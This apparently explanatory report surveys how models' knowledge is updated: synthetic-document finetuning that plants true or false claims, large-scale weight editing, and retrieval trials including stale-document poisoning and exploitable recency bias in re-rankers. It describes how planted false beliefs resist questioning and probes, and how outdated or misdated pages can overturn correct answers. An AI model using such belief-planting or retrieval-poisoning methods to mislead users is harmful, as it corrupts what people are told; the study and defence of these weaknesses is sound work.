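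Prompts and synthetic documents both changed how models handled related tasks. A model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F could even factor the extra heat into its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. The edit sometimes planted one part of a claim without changing what followed from it.

The prompted models often gave up their claims under pressure, but the models trained on documents mostly kept them. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The document-trained models often argued back, citing details from their training documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model. In one case, the model acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice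 but still chose 450°F.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model taught the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a passage.

Probes gave similar results. After a model was trained on documents to plant a false claim, a standard truth probe usually classified that claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, then searched its hidden states for a single direction that would separate the false claims from the true ones, including claims left out of the search. This method identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

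A genuine update, such as the news that Cole has replaced Baker, is like the claims that the probe missed, because it is plausible, recent and absent from the original training text. If the developer's source wrongly named Dunn instead, synthetic documents about Dunn would presumably work just as well. Questioning or probing the edited model might not expose the mistake. Since synthetic documents install true and false claims alike, the developer has to check the fact before training.

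AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it is designed for simple replacements, such as one name for another. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single sentences because their claims came with several paragraphs of supporting detail. Short sentences lost the context that connected them, and longer ones mixed that context into the key. Replacing Baker with Cole would suit AlphaEdit better, although the ripple tests show that even simple replacements cause problems.

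The extra detail also makes documents useful. A set of documents about Harrow could say when Baker left, what Baker did next and where Cole had worked before, so the model wouldn't have to infer every consequence from one changed name. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether a model trained this way would still correctly answer questions about specific past dates.

Planting a claim typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and generating the full set of 40,000 cost about $80 per claim. The finetuned models also tended to bring up the planted topic where it didn't belong. A model trained on a false history of the drug Relyvrio, for example, might mention the drug in general career advice about health policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a special marker before each planted document reduced this tendency but didn't eliminate it.

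### Thousands of edits

A developer who wants to keep a model current has to make many edits. Thede, Roth and colleagues built WikiBigEdit to test editing at that scale (*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, 2025). They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. Five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights initially got about 82% of the questions wrong.

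Specialised editing methods did worse than fairly ordinary training. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits, and WISE's accuracy fell back to roughly that of the unedited model within 10,000. Finetuning a small set of added weights worked better for about the first 100,000 questions, then deteriorated. Averaging the newly trained weights with the earlier ones after each batch slowed learning at first but made it much more stable.

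AlphaEdit was not among the methods in that test. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated its original experiments and got very similar success rates after 2,000 edits. When they continued to 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48% to 49% of the time, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. This may be because the edits had used up the free directions. But GPT-J, a 2021 model, was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, and they can't say whether it had really recovered.

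The damage extended well beyond the edited facts. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by the end. AlphaEdit also failed from the start on two small 2024 models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, probably because their layers are designed differently. Even where the usual measures looked excellent, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. A model can give "Cole" a higher probability than "Baker" and still be unable to write a sensible sentence about either. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused the incoherence.

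Newer methods last much longer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several of them share a step that rescales each change using running averages from all the edits so far. Removing this step made them collapse. With it, early edits helped later ones succeed, because the averages became more accurate. Their own version, StableEdit, made 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit to each of three models:

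| Model | Edited facts right before | Edited facts right after 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 39.1% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30.0% | 71.5% |

At about a tenth of a second per edit on Llama 3 8B, half a million edits would take about 14 hours. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports another method that still worked after about 20,000 edits made one at a time and kept the models' writing fluent. The early collapse at a few hundred edits therefore came from weaknesses in particular methods rather than from a limit on editing itself.

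But part of StableEdit's gain may have come from learning the answer format used in the test rather than new knowledge, because Llama 3 8B's accuracy on facts that the edits should have left alone also rose, from 39% to 54%. After 20,000 edits, the Mistral model got 79% of the edited facts right, but only 37% of the questions that required reasoning from one fact to another. WikiBigEdit also has no questions about who held a post in an earlier year, so a method could score well on it and still erase the model's knowledge of Baker's time at Harrow. All these long trials used models from 2024 or earlier with at most 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the much larger models of 2026.

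### Knowing what to edit

All these methods need someone to supply a list of facts to change. WikiBigEdit takes its list from Wikidata, where a change appears only after a contributor has recorded it. Many entries in the list were never outdated. For example, one question asks for the doctoral adviser of Omar Khayyám, a Persian scholar who died in the twelfth century. A contributor's mistake would enter the list in the same way as a real change, and the editing method would write it into the model.

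Predictions could narrow the search for outdated facts. Elbadry's drift probe can flag facts that have probably changed since the cutoff. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *NewsEdits 2.0*, trained models to predict from an article's wording which of its facts a later version would update, so that a language model could decline to answer questions about them. Either method might prompt a developer to check who runs Harrow, but neither can supply Cole's name. The developer would need a current, reliable source for that, and could put the source in the model's context instead of editing the weights.

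## Trials of search and retrieval

Retrieval, also called grounding, means fetching documents and placing them in a model's context so that the model can base its answer on them. With retrieval, a model whose training text ended in December 2024 could receive an article about Cole's appointment at Harrow. Whether the model then answers "Cole" depends on which pages the system fetches and which of them the model treats as true.

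### One question in six steps

Suppose someone asks this model in December 2026 who runs Harrow. A typical system answers in six steps and can gain or lose information about dates and sources at each one.

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The model allows for a change since 2024 | It is sure of "Baker" and answers from memory |
| Write the query | The query asks for the chief executive in December 2026 | The query has no date, or includes Baker's name and so matches old pages |
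| Rank the pages | The 2025 article about Cole comes first | A detailed 2022 profile of Adams matches the query better |
| Read the pages | The model sees each page's date and publisher | Extraction software has removed both |
| Reconcile conflicts | The model works out that the pages describe different periods | It chooses the name that appears most often |
| Cite a source | The answer links to the article and gives its date | The link leads to a page that doesn't support the answer |

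### What newer text adds

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) showed in an early trial, *FreshLLMs*, how much search could help. In April 2023, they tested GPT-4, whose training text ended in 2021, on 500 questions. They put ten search results in the prompt, each with its website, date, title and a short excerpt, sorted from oldest to newest so that the newest came just before the question. They also added five worked examples of how to reason from such results to a current answer. They counted an answer as right only if everything in it was true and up to date.

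| Kind of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| The answer never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| The answer changes every few years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| The answer changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| The question assumes something false | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All questions | 28.6% | 75.6% |

When the graders judged only the main answer, the overall gain was 31 points instead of 47. Part of the gain also came about because GPT-4 declined to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts when it had no search.

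The number of search results affected GPT-4's accuracy more than the source labels did. GPT-4 got 61.4% of questions right with one result and 77.6% with fifteen. When Vu and colleagues removed the labels (website, date and title) but kept the excerpts in date order, the score fell from 75.6% to 74.8%, a difference of four questions. Putting the excerpts in random order lowered it to 72.4%. GPT-4 may have needed the labels so little because Google had already done some of the choosing between sources by ranking the pages.

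More recent tests on changing facts also show large gains when the retrieved text is current. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, asked six open models 87 medical questions on which official advice had changed. Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024, got 64 right from memory. When the prompt included the current advice and an instruction to follow it, the model got all 87 right, and each of the other five got 86 or 87. Retrieval can therefore supply newer information that a model lacks. However, the researchers had already selected the right text for this test, and otherwise the model or the search system has to choose which text to use.

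### Deciding when to search

Searching takes time and money, so many systems search only when the model seems unsure. But the drift-probe tests showed that a model can be confident in an outdated answer. In the simulation by Elbadry and colleagues, the drift probe found 63% of the outdated answers by checking 20% of the questions, far more than a measure of the model's uncertainty found.

With the same number of checks, a probe trained to predict whether answers were correct found 29%, not much better than the 20% that random checks would find. The drift probe raised the model's overall accuracy to 76.5%, and matching that with the uncertainty measure required checking 29% of the questions. In a separate test on questions that the model could answer, the drift probe caught 66% of the outdated answers on average, while the best trigger based on existing methods caught 34%.

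These figures measure only how well each method chooses which questions to check. Every checked question automatically received the right answer, whereas a real search for Harrow's chief executive might return the 2022 profile. The models also had at most 9 billion weights. A probe needs access to hidden states, which outside users of commercial chatbots don't have. The formula based on how often a fact changed in the past doesn't need that access, but it found fewer of the outdated answers.

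### When an outdated page replaces a right answer

Searching can also make a right answer wrong. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept those a model answered correctly. They then added one outdated recommendation and counted the answer as poisoned if it was no longer right.

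Each "document" was a single line with a year and a recommendation. In the main tests, the line was worded as the "most current" documentation, and the model was prompted to follow it over prior knowledge. In these tests, four open models from 2024 gave up 17% to 91% of their right answers, depending on the model and subject. The rates were highest in medicine and mostly lowest in software. GPT-5.5, from 2026, gave up 74 of 83 right answers about medicine.

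Much of this effect came from the instruction. Ahmed and colleagues varied the wording for two small models on the medical questions:

| How the prompt presented the outdated line | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| With its year only | 37% | 30% |
| As the "most current" documentation | 61% | 34% |
| With its year and an instruction to follow it | 75% | 66% |
| As the "most current", with the same instruction | 76% | 66% |

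The first row is the closest to an ordinary search, and even there the outdated line overturned about a third of the right answers. A real page usually gives more clues to its age than a single line, and a real search returns several pages. Larger models might also resist the outdated line better without the instruction, but this comparison didn't include any.

A date alone did little to help the models. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the old recommendation and its date, and changed only the supposed date of the question. The recommendation still applied on the earlier date but not on the later one. Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. The smaller models improved much less.

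The larger models could therefore compare dates when they had the right ones. But a document's date doesn't show when its contents stopped being true. Harrow's 2022 annual report can't mention that Adams left in June 2023, so a model has to get that from another page or from memory.

Recognising old advice didn't reliably stop a model from using it. In a separate test, Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When the prompt told it to follow the outdated advice, it still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers. Models in the earlier tests similarly called fan fiction unreliable and then used it anyway.

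### Why "newest wins" is a poor rule

An obvious remedy is to rank newer pages higher. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with the formula

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely a page's meaning matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest page in the collection to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the page states that it replaces earlier guidance. For each question, the collection held one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were right, the formula reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but the poisoning rates were still between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the formula made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document.

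Even with correct dates, the formula would fail on the business directory that copied Harrow's 2022 profile in 2026. With invented similarity values, it gives these scores:

| Page | Similarity | Recency | Replacement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 profile naming Adams | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 2025 article on Cole replacing Baker | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 2026 copy of the profile naming Adams | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.950 |

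The copy gives the oldest claim in the collection the newest date, so that claim comes first instead of the article about Cole.

The rule also fails when the right answer is an old one. Answering "Who ran Harrow in 2024?" requires a page about Baker. Even a question about the present can depend on an old document. *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of students who enrolled before 2021. They still follow the old graduation requirements, so the newest version gives them the wrong answer.

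### Errors in both directions

In many search systems, a fast search picks candidate pages and a slower model, called a re-ranker, puts them in order. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions such as who now coaches Tottenham Hotspur. For each question, the re-ranker had to find one up-to-date Wikipedia passage among 50 others, many of them from older versions of the same article. Every passage included its date.

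Of the passages that a re-ranker placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were out of date. These percentages depend partly on how many outdated passages each set contained, but An and colleagues found that the re-rankers often preferred an older passage with more detail on the topic. The strongest, Qwen3-Reranker-8B from 2025, scored 66.3 out of 100 when the question asked for "the most recent" coach, and 58.5 when only the present tense showed that the question was about now.

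Other experiments found that models rank passages higher when they carry recent dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, rank 100 passages for each query. They then put an invented publication date before each passage, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last, one year apart, and had the models rank the passages again. The average date of the top ten moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years. This measure exaggerates the effect, because the original top ten had the oldest dates and any passage that replaced one of them would have raised the average.

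Some language models seem to prefer passages with recent dates. Fang and colleagues asked four language models to choose between passages that human judges had rated equally relevant, then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025. Qwen2.5-72B reversed 9% of its choices and Llama 3 8B reversed 25%. The researchers didn't test pairs with equal dates, so the added text itself may have caused some reversals, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. If newer models share this preference, website owners could easily exploit it, since fixing a typo is often enough to reset a page's "last updated" date.

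The two sets of results are compatible because Fang and colleagues changed only the dates, whereas in An's test the older passages also had different text. A recent date can make a model favor a passage, but a fuller match to the question matters more.

An and colleagues also measured what happens when a system corrects for age too strongly. They compared rankings for facts that change with rankings for facts that don't, using random dates for the second group. A higher score means that the right passages were nearer the top:

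| Ranking method | Facts that change | Facts that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B with its usual instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| With a separate score for recency | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| With an instruction optimised for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| With an instruction optimised for stable facts | 68.9 | 62.3 |

The recency score improved results on questions about changing facts but made them much worse on other questions, though real dates might do less harm than random ones. An and colleagues looked for better instructions by having a language model analyze the re-ranker's mistakes, rewrite the instruction, and combine versions that did well on different kinds of question. The best instructions came close to providing the recency score's benefit without its harm, possibly because a re-ranker that reads an instruction can consider the question's subject.

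### Matching a page to the right period

Nam and colleagues replace "newest wins" with a comparison between the time a question is about and the period in which a rule was in force. Their score is

score = (1 − α) × S + α × T

S is the similarity in meaning and T is the fit in time. The weight α is larger when the question states a time, and larger still when that time is precise. The fit is

T = e^(−γz)

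where γ sets the penalty for a poor match. The distance z is 0 for the candidate closest in time and 1 for the furthest. A page has no distance at all if the question's date falls within the period it covers. Otherwise, the distance is the gap to the nearest end of that period.

For the question "Who ran Harrow in June 2024?", Baker's page covers the right date. Adams left a year earlier and Cole started a year later, so their pages both have a z of 1. If γ is 1, T is 1 for Baker's page and 0.37 for the others. With an α of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8 for all three, Baker's page scores 0.90 and the others about 0.58. If the question were about December 2026, Cole's page would come first. The full method also uses the time when the user asked the question and the time when each page entered the collection.

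Nam and colleagues tested this on 12,000 machine-written Korean questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. Each document existed in several versions that differed in only a few clauses. The method raised the ranking score of an ordinary keyword search from 0.21 to 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler ways of using dates lowered the score. Adding the date to the query reduced it to 0.15. Removing pages whose dates didn't fit reduced it to 0.17, perhaps because one misread date is enough to remove the right page.

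Better ranking also led to better answers. GPT-5, used as a judge, rated the answers based on the new ranking better in 56% to 66% of comparisons, and those based on the old ranking better in 13% to 15%. But even filtering with perfect information about dates gave a ranking score of only 0.33, probably because the first search often missed the right document.

The method works best when documents state when they apply, as regulations often do. Most web pages don't, so the method uses the date they entered the collection instead. That would bring back the problem of the 2026 directory copy. The system also has to work out which period the question refers to. *Q-TIE* (2026) points out that fixed rules for words such as "before" and "in" fail on unfamiliar expressions, and proposes extracting the intended period from the question instead.

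### Scores for credibility

A satirical story can have the right date and still be false, so a system also needs a measure of credibility. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about a billion weights to rate a text's reliability from 0.1 to 1.0. A search system could attach such a rating to each passage before the answering model reads it.

The training labels started from publisher ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media and NewsGuard. Most of the texts came from highly rated publishers, so the researchers damaged some and lowered their scores to match. They multiplied a text's score by 0.4 when they replaced words with their opposites, and by 0.95 when they repeated words. On 500 recent news articles, the model's ratings differed from the reference scores by 0.10 on average.

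It is less clear whether the model would detect a well-written falsehood. Many of its low-scoring examples were texts with scrambled words or reversed meanings, and the ferry story would have neither. The ratings also don't account for a text's age, so Harrow's 2022 annual report would still deserve a high score.

A second model writes a short justification for each rating. When Chandra and colleagues gave it a different rating, such as 0.8 instead of 0.3, 89% of the justifications changed to match. The researchers treat this as a sign that the two parts work together. It also means a convincing justification is no evidence that the rating is right.

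Accurate ratings would help only if the answering model used them properly. In the earlier tests with named news sites, models followed even their own ratings only loosely.

### Models that rely less on memory

Another design makes a model depend more on the text it is given. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The numbering restarted in each document, so the model could learn how people write about chief executives without learning who runs Harrow. When someone asks a question, software replaces the names in the question and the retrieved pages in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

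As intended, these models could answer almost nothing from memory. With passages from a keyword search of Wikipedia, however, they did better than ordinary models trained on the same text with its names intact. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion weights:

| Test | Ordinary model: score | Placeholder model: score | Ordinary model: declined to answer | Placeholder model: declined to answer |
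|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The advantage was larger when the search had missed the right passage (62.7 against 54.3) than when it had found it (89.4 against 86.1). When the passage is missing, a model without remembered names has more reason to decline to answer, because it can't fill the gap with a remembered name as an ordinary model can.

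Cohen and colleagues trained their models on at most 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of Olmo 3's training data, and finetuned them separately for each test. These results don't show whether the method would work at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

The design also removes a defence against outdated pages. In Ahmed's tests, the models sometimes rejected old advice because they had learned the current advice, and a model that hasn't learned it can't do that. Replacing names may also hide the source. If the software replaces the names of a satirical newspaper and a news agency with numbered placeholders, the model can't use anything it might have learned about either. Cohen and colleagues left the dates in the text, so the model can still use those.

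### Checking that a page supports the answer

After the system writes an answer, a checker, usually another language model, can compare each claim with the page cited for it. The checker labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the page. These checks matter because chatbots often handle their sources badly, as the audit of news answers showed.

Cohen's placeholder models were also better at detecting made-up answers when the relevant text was available. On HaluBench, which tests this, the version with 1.7 billion weights was right 77.2% of the time, against 68.1% for the ordinary model. In another test, the models could call a search tool but had to either base their answers on the results or decline to answer. The placeholder models gave fewer answers that the retrieved text didn't support than the ordinary models did.

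A check like this can catch an invented name or a link to the wrong page, but not a false claim that the cited page supports. "Adams runs Harrow" would pass if the answer cited the 2022 profile. So would Google's advice to eat rocks, which linked to a copy of the satirical article that recommended it. To catch the error about Harrow, the checker would have to test whether the profile supports the claim for December 2026, and it would probably need a second page showing that Adams had left.
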